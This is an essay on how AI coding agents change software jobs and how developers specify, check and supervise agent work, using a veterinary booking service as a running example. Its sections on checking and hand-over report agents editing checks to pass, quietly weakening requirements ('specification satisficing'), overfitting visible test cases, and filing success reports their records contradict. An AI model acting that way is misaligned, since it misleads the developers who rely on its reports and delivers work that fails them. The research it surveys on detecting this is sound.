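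Demirer and colleagues stress that these are associations. The data don't record whether anyone skipped a check between two tasks, and skipping those checks is the purpose of a chain. People may use AI for neighbouring tasks just because the tasks are alike, and a language model asked to order a list may well put similar tasks together. In the business-process data, each step was labelled with the most similar O*NET task, so two similarly worded neighbours could automatically receive the same label. The results fit the model, but the similarity of neighbouring tasks is a simpler explanation that fits them fairly well too. They also come from chatbot conversations, most of them too early to reveal much about the long chains that coding agents now run.

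### Hand-off costs and the boundaries of jobs

When unfinished work passes from one person to another, the first has to explain what they did and why, and the second has to understand it. Demirer and colleagues call the time this takes a hand-off cost. It tends to be low at a natural break in the work, such as a finished design or a signed-off specification, and high in the middle of a task.

Firms accept hand-offs because specialists are cheaper. In the model, a worker's hourly wage includes pay for every skill the job requires, and the firm pays that wage even while the worker does easy work. A university, for example, pays a professor's rate even for wiping the board. It could hire someone cheaper to do that, but finding and instructing them in the middle of a lecture would cost more than it saved.

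Suppose design, coding and testing require skills of 3, 1 and 2, and take 1, 2 and 2 hours. Each person's hourly wage equals the total skill their job requires. With a specialist for each task, the wage bill is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 9. If one person both designs and codes, it is 4 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 16. But suppose handing off work also takes the person doing it three hours between design and coding, and half an hour between coding and testing. The three specialists then cost 18.5 and the two-person team costs 18, so having the designer write the code is slightly cheaper. The paper gives these numbers but doesn't name the tasks.

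If an agent does the coding, and checking its code takes half an hour and a skill of only 0.5, the best arrangement is for the designer to supervise the agent and someone else to do the testing, which costs 11. Having a different person supervise the agent would raise the cost to 16.5, because the designer would still have to spend three hours explaining the design. On these numbers, people who keep the design should also supervise the agents that implement it.

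With other numbers, it could be better to use more specialists. AI can write summaries and documentation that make it easier to pass work on. But it also reduces the skill and time that the delegated tasks require, which makes it easier for one person to do several of them. Demirer and colleagues therefore don't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower. Garicano, Li and Wu likewise argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that AI's effect on an occupation depends on how hard it is to separate its tasks. In Gans's *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026), AI can change job boundaries without automating anything, by helping people pick up the context of work that someone else started.

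Under the wage rule, delegating the coding can lower an architect's pay. In the example, an architect earns 4 an hour for designing and coding, but 3.5 for designing and checking an agent's code. Pay falls because the job requires less skill, even though the team produces the same result with less labour. It wouldn't fall if checking code took as much skill as writing it.

### The value of the remaining tasks

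In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10%. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans asks when that 10% grows into a more productive job and when there is less work to do.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 theory of production, in which one bad component can ruin everything, to the tasks within a single job. Kremer named the theory after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The qualities of the tasks multiply, so a brilliant design that nobody implements properly is worth very little. When a machine takes over a task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better.

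Suppose a developer divides the working day equally between design, implementation and testing, and the quality of each equals the share of time spent on it. Output is the product of the three qualities, 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.037. A machine then takes over implementation at a quality of 0.2, below the developer's 0.33. The developer can now spend half the day on design and half on testing, so output rises 35% to 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. Here, any machine with a quality above 0.148 would raise output.

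Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives a general condition for delegation to raise output. A worker with productivity *a* splits *h* hours equally among *n* tasks, producing output of (*ah*/*n*)ⁿ. If machines of quality θ take over *k* tasks, output becomes θᵏ × (*ah*/(*n* − *k*))ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Output certainly rises if the machines match the worker's earlier quality on each task, *ah*/*n*, and it can rise when they are somewhat worse.

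How much worse the machine can be than the person depends on how useful the extra time is. A developer who thinks about a design for twice as long may not make it twice as good. If quality rises only with the square root of time, a machine that takes over one task in three has to be at least 67% as good as the person was, compared with 44% in the original example. The model also assumes that automation takes none of the worker's time, whereas in the chaining model checking is the main burden. If supervising the machine of quality 0.2 took more than about 14% of the developer's day, output would be lower than without the machine.

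Because output is the product of the quality of each task, automating one task changes the value of automating the next. Suppose machines have a quality of 0.5 and each costs 0.1 units of output. With one machine, output is 0.125, or 0.025 after costs, which is worse than the 0.037 produced without machines. With two machines, the developer spends the whole day on the remaining task and output is 0.25, or 0.05 after costs. A firm would therefore automate both tasks or neither. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that firms may automate several tasks at once even when machines improve smoothly.

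For architects, the O-ring model predicts higher pay while the design remains a bottleneck, the stage that limits total output however fast the others become. If agents do everything else, the quality of the design multiplies the value of all their work. But as agents improve, the architect becomes more valuable at first and then less. Suppose the architect spends the whole day on design, with quality 1, while machines of quality θ do the other two tasks. Output is then θ², and replacing the architect with a third machine would reduce it to θ³. The difference, which is what the architect adds, is 0.125 when θ is 0.5, peaks at 0.148 when θ is two-thirds, and falls to 0.081 at 0.9 and zero at 1. One reader of Imas's article reached roughly the same conclusion in a comment, but expected the drop to be sudden.

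Imas adds that firms have more reason to automate a job with few tasks, because automating the last task lets them stop paying the worker. This may be a risk for architects in particular, because someone who has delegated everything except the design has very few tasks left.

When each person produces more, a firm may employ fewer people or more, depending on how much demand rises as prices fall. Imas gives the example of ten workers who each make one calculator a day and then become able to make ten. If customers want no more calculators than before, nine workers lose their jobs. If lower prices increase sales more than proportionally, the firm hires. Demand for software might respond strongly to price, since clinics that could never afford a custom booking system might now order one, but we can't determine that from the O-ring model alone.

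### Whether the remaining work needs more expertise

Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* compares accounting clerks with stock and inventory clerks. Computers took over routine work in both occupations, such as reconciling bank statements and compiling inventories. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of US accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Over the same period, the number of inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

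Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the tasks that remained. Accounting clerks still had to solve problems that required training, so their work became harder on average and fewer people qualified for it. Inventory clerks lost some of the most demanding parts of their job and were left with tasks such as counting and stocking, which many more people could do. The same kind of automation can therefore reduce the number of workers and raise pay in one occupation, while doing the opposite in another.

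In the formal model, a worker can do any task up to their level of expertise. To hold a job, they must be able to do every task in it that machines can't. As automation moves from easier to harder tasks, pay in an occupation rises as long as at least one expert task remains. Once machines can do the last one, anyone can enter the occupation, and pay drops abruptly to the level of unskilled work. In the O-ring calculation, pay also rose and then fell, but the fall was gradual.

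Autor and Thompson tested the theory on 303 US occupations, using official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They measured expertise by vocabulary, assuming that specialists use words that are rare elsewhere. The measure is imperfect because some fairly rare words, such as "mop", don't indicate expertise, so they corrected for rare words that most schoolchildren know. Occupations that lost inexpert tasks tended to gain in pay and shrink in employment, and those that lost expert tasks did the reverse. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because each clerk could do more and customers didn't want that much more accounting.

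For an architect, the predicted effect on pay depends on whether implementation was the easier or the harder part of the job. Delegating the programming should raise the pay of someone whose scarce skill is deciding how a hospital's systems should fit together, if many others could do the programming, but lower the pay of someone whose scarce skill is writing very fast database code for fairly obvious designs. Brooks thought that implementation involved as much invention as architecture, so the second kind of developer may not be unusual. More people would also enter the field if those with no programming experience could specify and accept software themselves.

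In the chaining model, Demirer and colleagues base the wage on the sum of all the skills in a job, so an architect who no longer needs to code earns less. In Gans's model of task bundling, pay instead follows the most expert task in the job, so losing an easier skill has no direct effect on the wage. Gans's assumption seems more realistic for senior people, whom firms often hire for one scarce ability, but the two assumptions would be worth testing against each other on software jobs. Gans also finds that an expert's job can survive while the less expert job that supplied its routine work disappears, which could leave fewer jobs for beginners.

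Autor and Thompson's theory and the O-ring model both assume that the remaining tasks stay in the same job. Harford (2025), in *Whose job is safe from AI?*, notes that jobs are mostly bundles of tasks that are most efficiently done by one person, so removing some tasks changes the rest. But firms can also regroup the remaining tasks. In Gans's example, AI now reads a radiologist's images. The hospital could have the radiologist both consult and monitor the AI, or it could give the monitoring to a separate specialist. If software firms similarly separated designing from accepting agents' work, the effect on the architect's pay would depend on which job the architect got.

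### Implementation skill and judgment

In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) distinguish implementation skill from two kinds of judgment. Opportunity judgment is the ability to notice that something could be better. Payoff judgment is knowing what to do with a result, as when a doctor chooses a treatment after a correct diagnosis. At the clinic, noticing that receptionists waste an hour a day on the telephone takes opportunity judgment, building the booking page takes implementation skill, and recognising whether the finished page solves the problem takes payoff judgment.

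In the simplest version of the model, a person looks for an improvement, implements it and looks again, until they can't find another. If the chance of finding one is γ each time, and each is worth *M* after costs, the expected value of the work is γ*M*/(1 − γ). Someone with a γ of 0.5 makes one improvement on average, while someone with a γ of 0.9 makes nine. If a tool doubles *M* from 1 to 2 for both of them, the value of the first person's work rises from 1 to 2 and the second's from 9 to 18, so the gap grows from 8 to 16. In this model, a tool that raises *M* always makes opportunity judgment, the ability to find improvements, more valuable.

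Implementation skill loses some of its advantage because the tool does part of what the skilled person used to do. In the version of the model that Agrawal and colleagues use to study wages, a person with half as much implementation skill as another gets twice the benefit from each improvement in the tool. Payoff judgment, the ability to make use of a success, becomes worth more only if attempts succeed more often. They may not, because people put in less effort when they have a good tool.

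Pay may therefore become more equal at first, as weaker implementers catch up, and less equal later, as people with better opportunity judgment pull ahead. In the model, this happens only if people initially differ enough in implementation skill. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026) uses a different model and finds that inequality also falls and then rises in many cases, depending partly on whether people who are good at one task tend to be good at others.

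The evidence so far is mostly about the equalising effect. Agrawal and colleagues cite studies in which AI helped inexperienced programmers and call centre workers most. They also cite an experiment at a university debating competition, where an AI tool improved weaker debaters' clarity and stronger debaters' credibility and rebuttals. They interpret clarity as implementation, and credibility and rebuttals as judgment. That is reasonable, but the experiment wasn't designed to separate implementation from judgment.

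Under this model, the spread of architects' pay is more likely to widen than the average is to rise. Two architects may earn the same today, one because they notice what users need and the other because they can build anything quickly. Agents make the second ability easier to replace. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, similarly find that changes in the tasks within a job have large and uneven effects on earnings, because workers have different combinations of skills.

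Better tools may also change who should be in charge. Agrawal and colleagues consider a team in which one person is better at finding opportunities and another is better at judging results, and ask which of them should control implementation. When tools are poor, it should be whoever is better at implementing. As tools narrow the gap in implementation skill, judgment and the effort of communicating matter more. At the clinic, a vet who knows exactly what the booking system should do could direct the agent and consult a developer only when there is something to check.

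The optimistic part of the model assumes that people keep the judgment. Agrawal and colleagues argue that better tools can make full automation less attractive, because an automated system has to use judgment that somebody specified in advance, while a person with the same tool can adapt. But they assume that the tool improves while the automated system's judgment stays the same. That assumption fits computer-aided design software, one of their main examples, better than it fits coding agents, which already make perhaps 30% of the planning decisions in a typical Claude Code session. If agents' judgment improves along with their coding, full automation may become more attractive.

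## Turning a design into work an agent can carry out

In the reminder-email example, the developer saved the most time by making the one real decision first and delegating the rest in a single run. A whole project needs more preparation because it involves many decisions, and the agents' pieces have to fit together. The veterinary clinic's booking service is mostly ordinary software, but its rule for allocating scarce appointments is new. On a busy Monday, 35 owners may compete for 24 appointments, and existing booking software doesn't include this clinic's view of who should get them.

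### Settling the decisions

Suppose the vets start with the idea that the most urgent animals should come first. The developer asks about particular cases and finds that this leaves a lot open. Does the owner judge the urgency, or does a nurse? Can an emergency displace an appointment that someone booked three weeks ago? The clinic eventually settles on a rule:

- A nurse classes each request as an emergency, urgent or routine, because owners might exaggerate.
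- The clinic holds back four appointments a day for emergencies and releases the unused ones at noon.
- More urgent requests go first. Within a class, whoever has waited longest goes first.
- An emergency can displace a routine appointment up to two hours before it starts, but the clinic never displaces the same owner twice.

An agent could have filled in all these details plausibly, and the clinic might not have noticed for months. *Phase 3*, a guide to implementation with agents from the software consultancy Atomic Object, advises teams to settle any product, design, data or architecture decision before delegating work that depends on it, because otherwise the agent makes the decision with less knowledge than the team has.

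Agents can help find the open decisions, though. In the guide's example, a company pays for a fixed number of software seats, and the agent's first design kept a running count of occupied seats. When the developer asked the agent to look for weaknesses, it found that two administrators could invite people into the last seat at the same moment and both succeed. The developer then had the system count the seats from the records each time, and made each invitation a single operation that either succeeds or fails as a whole. The clinic would have the same problem if two owners clicked on the last appointment at once, and the vets would probably never think to mention it.

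### Dividing the project at stable interfaces

In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), the computer scientist David Parnas compared two ways to divide a small indexing program. The program takes a list of lines, produces every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. Parnas thought most programmers would divide it by steps, into modules that read the lines, rotate them, sort them and print them. But all of these modules would depend on how the program stores the lines in memory, so if the programmers later packed the characters differently, they would have to change every module.

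Parnas preferred to start by listing the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and to hide each one inside a module. One module would store the lines and offer functions for reading them, such as one that returns a given character of a given word. These functions form the module's interface, the only part of it that other modules rely on. As long as the interface stays the same, programmers can change how the characters are stored without changing the other modules.

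Following Parnas, the clinic's developer puts the allocation rule in one module of the booking service, the storage of appointments in another and the sending of messages in a third. The rest of the service can use the allocation module to find out who should get an appointment, but has no access to the rule itself. If the clinic later holds back six appointments instead of four, the developer changes only the allocation module. If the developer had instead divided the service by steps, separate modules would receive requests, search the calendar, rank the owners, save the booking and send the messages. Most of them would depend on the format of the appointment records, and several would contain parts of the allocation rule.

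Parnas described a module as an assignment of responsibility, and expected separate groups to work on their modules with little communication. This suits agents well, because an agent that builds the booking page needs a short list of functions instead of the whole project. The developer can also study the allocation rule closely without reading the code for the emails. However, an agent can usually open any file, and it may read the appointment records directly if that is quickest. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* warns that generated code doesn't automatically respect hidden design decisions, so the developer needs some way to enforce them.

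Parnas relied on two examples. One was the indexing program, which he said a good programmer could write in a week or two. He acknowledged that his view that his version was easier to understand was subjective. The other was a translator for a programming notation, where one division into modules suited several quite different versions. *Skeleton Coding* (Golatkar, Achille and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea on agents. A skeleton lists a program's data types, modules and functions, with each function's inputs and outputs, but leaves out the code inside. Some skeletons also include contracts, which are conditions that must hold before and after a function runs. The researchers generated various kinds of specification from finished programs and had agents rebuild the programs without seeing the originals. Across three benchmarks and four models, agents failed 40.7% of the tests when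 given the best specifications that described only behaviour, and 21.0% when given the best skeletons.

A skeleton helps partly because it lets people test the inside of a program. Golatkar and colleagues imagine a program with *n* stages, each of which combines one new bit of input (a 0 or 1) with one bit from the previous stage. Each stage has only four possible inputs, so 4*n* tests can check all the stages separately. Someone who sees only the final output may need 2ⁿ tests, because later stages can hide an earlier error. With 20 stages, that is 80 tests compared with about a million. Real programs are rarely this hard to test, but adding a skeleton with contracts still raised the pass rate from 64.0% to 70.9% even when agents could run the original program on any input.

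The clinic's developer shouldn't expect the same improvement. The researchers derived their skeletons from programs that already worked, while the developer has to choose the modules in advance and may choose badly.

### A weak specification and its repair

Suppose the developer now wants an agent to build the part that fills cancelled appointments. A weak specification would be:

> When someone cancels, offer the appointment to the most urgent patient on the waiting list. It should be fast and fair.

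The agent would have to guess how long an owner has to reply and what "fair" means. It might also write its own ranking of the owners, which would give the clinic two allocation rules that could drift apart. A repaired version might be:

> Purpose: fill cancelled appointments without a receptionist phoning owners.
>
> Interface: get the next owner from the allocation module. Do not rank owners anywhere else.
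>
> Behaviour: text one owner at a time. If the owner declines or has not replied after 15 minutes, withdraw the offer and text the next. Make no new offers in the 45 minutes before the appointment.
>
> Always true: an appointment never has two owners, even if two people reply in the same second.
>
> Example: Luna and Rex are both urgent, and Luna has waited longer. Milo is routine. Someone cancels the 14:00 appointment at 10:00. Luna's owner gets a text at once. If nobody replies, Rex's owner gets one at 10:15 and Milo's at 10:30.
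>
> Outside this task: the allocation rule, the medical records and the existing tests.
>
> If this brief doesn't cover a case, stop and ask.

Several of these items also appear in a template in Microsoft's *Agentic-Agile* (2026), which covers the interfaces to implement, the existing behaviour to preserve, testable acceptance criteria and what the task excludes. A sample instruction in Osmani's *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates* (2026) also requires the agent to report the checks it ran, the remaining risks and any decision a person still has to make.

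The repaired version leaves out how to store the offers or time the 15 minutes, because nothing else in the service depends on those choices. In his own example, Parnas specified the order in which one module listed the rotations, although the other modules didn't need it. He later called this a design error because it ruled out some good programs. Too much detail can also harm an agent's work. When Golatkar and colleagues added correct but overly detailed contracts to their best skeletons, agents passed fewer tests, especially those using smaller models.

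In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 people who write specifications for agents, and examined online discussions and 266 public projects. The interviewees agreed that a specification should record what the developer wants, but many also included implementation details. These details may help the agent at the time, but they make the specification more likely to become wrong as the code changes. Interviewees reported that specifications made agents more reliable but required more planning and reviewing. They used them only for some work, mostly new features. A small fix, such as correcting a spelling mistake on the booking page, probably doesn't need a full specification.

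Changing a specification creates a further risk. *SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the same final requirements either directly or as a series of revisions. Average accuracy was nearly the same, but in 35 of 100 sets of trials where the agent succeeded with the direct version, it failed with at least one of the revised versions. Ordinary variation between runs could explain some of these failures. Even so, a developer who changes the reply time from 15 minutes to 20 might as well rewrite that line instead of adding a correction at the bottom.

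Some developers write the specification last. In a podcast from Tessl, a company that sells tools for reviewing agents' code, Ryan Lopopolo of OpenAI discussed why it is easier to build something first and then extract the specification from it. This fits Brooks's view that clients can't specify a program properly until they have tried some versions of it. The clinic could let a receptionist use a rough waiting list for a day before deciding that owners should have 15 minutes to reply.

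### Supplying the context

A specification covers one task, but the agent also needs to know about the surrounding project. Birgitta Böckeler of the consultancy Thoughtworks points out in *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) that human developers have absorbed their team's conventions, and know what the organisation is trying to achieve and which flaws it tolerates for business reasons. An agent can't tell which conventions are essential and which are only habits unless somebody writes that down.

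Teams interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) wrote recurring mistakes, historical constraints and conventions into rule files and troubleshooting guides. They tried to give the agent only the parts it needed at each point, since too much material can overload it. Some teams configured their agents to pause when a task required knowledge that nobody had recorded, so that a developer could find the person who had it.

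The clinic's developer could write a page about the modules and a short record of each decision and the reason for it. The developer could also watch the receptionists allocate last week's appointments by hand. Whenever their choices differ from the new rule, either they have made a mistake or the rule is missing something.

### Checking the work and the design

The developer should write the acceptance checks before the agent starts, so that nobody adjusts them to fit the result. For the allocation rule, the vets could decide 30 past cases by hand. The developer could then give the agent ten as examples and keep the other 20 for testing, because an agent can write code that fits the cases it has seen and fails on the rest. For the storage module, a test could send 100 simultaneous requests for the same appointment and confirm that exactly one succeeds.

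Agents can also write checks, but they often get them wrong. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), four coding agents wrote checks from a specification for each of 291 tasks. Their checks caught a program that broke the specification and accepted one that followed it on only 45% to 63% of the tasks. They missed the violation on 18% to 35% and rejected correct work on 15% to 27%. An agent can also pass a check without doing what the developer meant, sometimes by editing the check. In an example from Osmani, a developer asks for a new sign-in method, the page has room for only three, and the agent removes one that customers wanted to make room for it.

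Automatic checks on each module also reduce the work an agent must redo after a failure. Golatkar and colleagues show that if a developer can test only the finished program, the expected number of attempts at the whole program is the product of the modules' 1/α values, where α is the chance of getting a module right. If each module has its own check, the agent retries only the faulty ones, and the expected number of module attempts is the sum of those values. With five modules and an 80% chance of getting each right, the agent would build about 15 modules on average if it could test only the whole program, compared with about six if it could check each module separately. This assumes that the checks are reliable and that modules which pass them work together. In the chaining model of Demirer and colleagues, extra checks took up a person's time. Automatic checks avoid most of that work once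 somebody has written them.

The developer can check design rules in the same way. A structural test reads the code and reports forbidden connections between modules. At the clinic, it could reject any change that makes the booking page read the appointment records directly. The error message could name the function to use instead, so that the agent can correct itself. Böckeler recommends such tests because they are fast and give the same result every time. Another AI model can judge the meaning of the code, but its reviews are slower, more expensive and less consistent.

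A structural test can't show that the developer chose good modules. Parnas noted that a program can have a tidy hierarchy and still expose important design decisions in its interfaces.

Checks are most useful from the beginning. Microsoft's guide reports that its author added automated checks only after several rounds of agent work, and then had to reopen and redevelop finished features because the agents had built on untested assumptions.

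For the whole booking service, the division might look like this:

| Part | Who does it | What the developer hands over | How the clinic accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation rule | The vets and developer decide it; an agent writes the code | The rule, the interface and ten of the vets' cases | The code decides the other 20 cases correctly, and the developer reads all of it |
| Appointment storage | The developer designs it; an agent builds it | The interface and the ban on double bookings | Only one of 100 simultaneous requests succeeds |
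| Filling cancelled appointments | An agent | The repaired specification | Tests cover the example, late replies and simultaneous replies |
| Booking page | An agent | A sketch and the functions it may use | Browser tests pass, and a receptionist tries it |
| Moving the old client list | An agent writes the script; the developer runs it | Both formats and a copy of the data | A trial on the copy loses nothing, and a backup exists |
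| Receptionists' guide | An agent | The working service and a list of daily tasks | A new receptionist can follow it |

### OpenAI's product with no hand-written code

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) is OpenAI's own account of an experiment in which a team built a software product without writing any code by hand. Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote everything, including the tests and documentation. The first commit was in late August 2025. Five months later, the project had about a million lines of code and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. The team grew from three engineers to seven. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product, some of them daily, and outside testers also had access.

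Lopopolo estimates that the work took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, but there was no hand-written version to compare it with. The line count is also a poor measure of the achievement, partly because Codex sometimes rewrote functions that the team could have taken from a public library.

Lopopolo attributes the slow early progress to an underspecified environment rather than a lack of ability in Codex. The engineers broke large goals into small pieces and described each one to the agent. When it failed, they asked what it was missing, such as a tool or a rule, and had Codex add it. They also set priorities, turned users' feedback into acceptance criteria and checked the outcomes. Testing by people became the bottleneck, so they let Codex run the application, operate it in a browser and read its logs. People could review the pull requests but didn't have to, and agents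 did most of the reviewing. The project grew by nearly 700 lines per pull request, and each engineer averaged 3.5 pull requests a day, so to read everything closely, each engineer would have had to read over 2,000 lines a day.

The team kept much of the design in documents. They first tried one large instruction file, but it took up space that the agent needed for the task, and its rules soon went out of date. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that pointed to a folder of design documents, plans and records of past decisions. If the engineers agreed on a pattern in a chat, somebody had to add it to the project's files, since Codex couldn't see the chat. Automatic checks looked for missing links and outdated pages, and an agent regularly searched for documents that no longer matched the code.

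The team also enforced a fixed structure. Codex had to divide each business area into the same layers, from data types to the user interface, and code in one layer could use another only in a permitted direction. Automatic checks, which Codex also wrote, rejected violations. Within these boundaries, the agent could choose how to write the code. For example, it had to check the form of any data entering the system, but could choose the method. In a later interview quoted in CodeWisdom's *Awe and Harness* (2026), an article from a software engineering group at Fudan University, Lopopolo said the project had probably consisted of 500 packages. That would be far too many for seven people, but he thought it made sense if each person directed 10 to 50 agents.

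Even with this structure, Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the code, including bad ones, and the engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up. They later wrote their preferences down as rules and had agents scan for violations and propose repairs, most of which a person could review in under a minute.

Outside engineers found the account interesting but incomplete. Böckeler (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, observed that the measures mostly protect the internal quality of the code, and that the account doesn't explain how the team verified that the product did what users needed. The criticism is fair, although Lopopolo does describe Codex reproducing bugs and recording videos of the repairs. The account gives no defect rate, and if an agent misunderstands a feature, its video can show the wrong behaviour running without errors. Böckeler also noted that OpenAI benefits if people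 believe AI can maintain code, and doubted whether adding such a harness to an old, disorderly project would be worth the effort.

CodeWisdom also stresses that the team started from nothing, while most companies have to extend systems that are years old. It adds that tests can't cover every combination of circumstances, that instructions in ordinary language are imprecise, and that nobody has a good way to express a quality such as conceptual integrity as an automatic rule. Lopopolo concedes that OpenAI doesn't know how well the design will hold together over several years, and he warns others not to expect the same results without a similar investment in their own projects.

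### Where the hand-over fails

Suppose the clinic's receptionists always give diabetic animals the first operation of the day, because long fasting is risky for them, but nobody has written this down. The agent's allocation module schedules a diabetic cat for three in the afternoon and passes every test. *PRAXIS* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which the code had to follow two unwritten agreements between parts of a system. The agent never searched for them, and its reasoning contained no sign that it had noticed a gap. An instruction to stop and ask doesn't help when the agent has no reason to think anything is missing. The vets' 30 cases might help, but only if one of them involves a diabetic animal.

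Requirements can also conflict. The specification for cancelled appointments requires a text at once, but the clinic may have a rule against texting owners before eight in the morning. If someone cancels a ten o'clock appointment at seven, the agent has to break one of the two, and the developer may not find out which. The developer can prevent this by ranking the requirements in advance.

Agents sometimes see a conflict where none exists, or find another reason to weaken a requirement. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, studied cases in which an agent considers a choice that meets a requirement and then adopts one that doesn't. The agent may reinterpret the requirement, assume that some situations won't arise, settle for a weaker version, or decide that another requirement takes priority. In one task, the agent had to write a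 function that repairs the faulty fields in a record and preserves the good ones. It planned to change only the faulty fields, but then chose a method that could overwrite the good ones. In its reasoning, it described this as "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The code failed two of 69 tests, so the whole task counted as a failure.

Asking an agent to look for its own mistakes doesn't help much, because it doesn't treat the choice as a mistake. Wang and Zhang instead had the agent act as an adviser to the people who wrote the task and report where it had decided to handle a requirement differently. They then told it that the requirements would stay as they were and had it check each choice again before writing code. On a benchmark of 113 long tasks, this raised GPT-5.6-Luna's success rate from 44% to 50%. In a single run without the adviser role, the rate was no better than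 with no intervention. The improvement is modest, but a developer can easily ask for such a report, and it may also reveal a requirement that really is ambiguous.

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how far agents' finished work departs from a specification. A coding agent received a written requirement and had to build a new agent, or extend or improve an existing one. For the building and extending tasks, it could test its work on two example cases. The researchers then scored the finished agent from 0 to 100 on six hidden cases, which covered parts of the requirement that the examples left out.

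The best of five models averaged 19.1 on building new agents and 31.6 on extending existing ones. Eleven attempts to build an agent scored at least 90 on the visible examples at the end of development but averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One of these agents, which was supposed to answer questions about databases, sorted requests by phrases from the two visible examples and ran queries written for those examples, so it failed on all six hidden cases.

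Reading the code didn't reveal which results worked. An AI reviewer gave the new agents that scored zero an average of 44.2 out of 100 for code quality and the others 45.8, excluding agents built by the weakest model. When the task was to extend an existing agent, 28 of the 33 delivered results left some requested feature absent, unused or incomplete. The coding agents' own reports were more reliable, but not enough to replace a test. The agents' records contradicted claims of success in nine of 61 final reports, but didn't contradict any of the 21 reports that admitted a failure or unfinished work.

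The researchers also varied the instructions on two tasks, with three attempts under each condition:

| Change | Average score, translating PDFs | Average score, making slides |
|---|---|---|
| From no examples to two | 0.0 to 34.3 | 4.2 to 33.5 |
| From two examples to four | 34.3 to 33.2 | 33.5 to 15.2 |
| Adding a prescribed design | 39.2 to 40.4 | 29.6 to 7.4 |
| Adding an instruction to invent and run further tests | 39.2 to 48.9 | 29.6 to 31.2 |

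The comparisons of examples use four hidden cases and the others use six, so the starting scores differ. A couple of examples helped a lot, but adding more did not. The prescribed design made the slides much worse, which seems to contradict the results on skeletons, but it was a page of prose about components and how they connect rather than a list of exact functions and data types. Golatkar and colleagues also found that prose designs helped less than code-like ones. Three attempts are too few to settle the matter because scores can vary a lot. On a different task, another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 33, 33 and 91.

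AgentSWE's scores probably understate what the clinic's developer could expect. Building an agent is harder than building a booking page, and nobody corrected the work along the way, whereas OpenAI's engineers did so throughout their experiment. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and older or smaller ones, so newer models such as GPT-6 Astra may do better. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of 642 more conventional programming tasks, Wang and Zhang found that GPT-5.6-Luna succeeded 91% of the time without any special help. The large gap between visible and hidden cases is harder to dismiss, because it appeared again when the researchers gave one model more time per case and rebuilt all ten new agents. The rebuilt agents averaged 70.3 on the visible cases and 31.5 on the hidden ones.

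## Supervising agents and deciding what to accept

Even with a good specification, a developer has to decide how closely to watch an agent, when to step in and what to check before merging its work. Engineers faced similar decisions decades before coding agents, when autopilots and industrial robots took over work that people had done by hand.

### Sheridan's five stages of supervisory control

The engineer Thomas Sheridan studied how people direct such machines, an activity known as supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define it as initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, describe Sheridan's framework as five stages. A pilot with an autopilot might go through them like this:

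- Plan: work out what the aircraft and the autopilot can do, and choose a route and its limits.
- Teach: turn the plan into settings, such as a heading and an altitude.
- Monitor: watch the instruments to see whether the flight is going as intended.
- Intervene: enter a new heading to avoid a storm, or take the controls.
- Learn: think about what happened and use it in planning the next flight.

A pilot who sets a new heading goes from Intervene back to Teach, and may repeat this short loop many times in one flight. The longer loop runs through Learn to the next Plan.

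In a list published by HFES, a society for human factors research, Sheridan counts diagnosing a problem as a separate function. Diagnosis matters with coding agents too, because the right response depends on whether the agent misread the specification, lacked some information or just made a mistake. Sheridan also thought people and machines usually do better together than alone, but that the list doesn't settle what the person should do in a particular setting.

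Unlike an autopilot, which holds the heading that the pilot enters, a coding agent works out how to reach a goal. Park and colleagues therefore asked whether Sheridan's stages still describe what supervisors do.

### Seven stages for coding agents

Park and colleagues watched 19 developers work with their usual agents on their own projects, such as moving a blog to a new database or fixing errors in a trading system. All had at least three years of professional or graduate research experience. Each worked for about 40 minutes while thinking aloud, then drew a diagram of how they supervised the agent. The researchers derived a set of stages from the first eight sessions and revised it while comparing it with the other eleven.

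| Stage | What the developer does | Closest stage in Sheridan's framework | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Writes down goals, limits and success criteria, often with an agent's help | Plan and the first Teach | Monitor or Wait |
| Monitor | Reads the agent's reasoning, commands and changes as it works | Monitor | Wait, Review, or Plan if something is fundamentally wrong |
| Wait | Does something else while the agent works | None | Monitor or Review |
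| Review | Runs tests, reads code and tries the finished feature | Part of Monitor | Teach, Manual Fix, Update Assets or a new task |
| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct | Teach, after Intervene | Monitor or Wait |
| Manual Fix | Corrects the work by hand | Intervene | Review |
| Update Assets | Records a lesson in files that guide later work (optional) | Learn | Plan |

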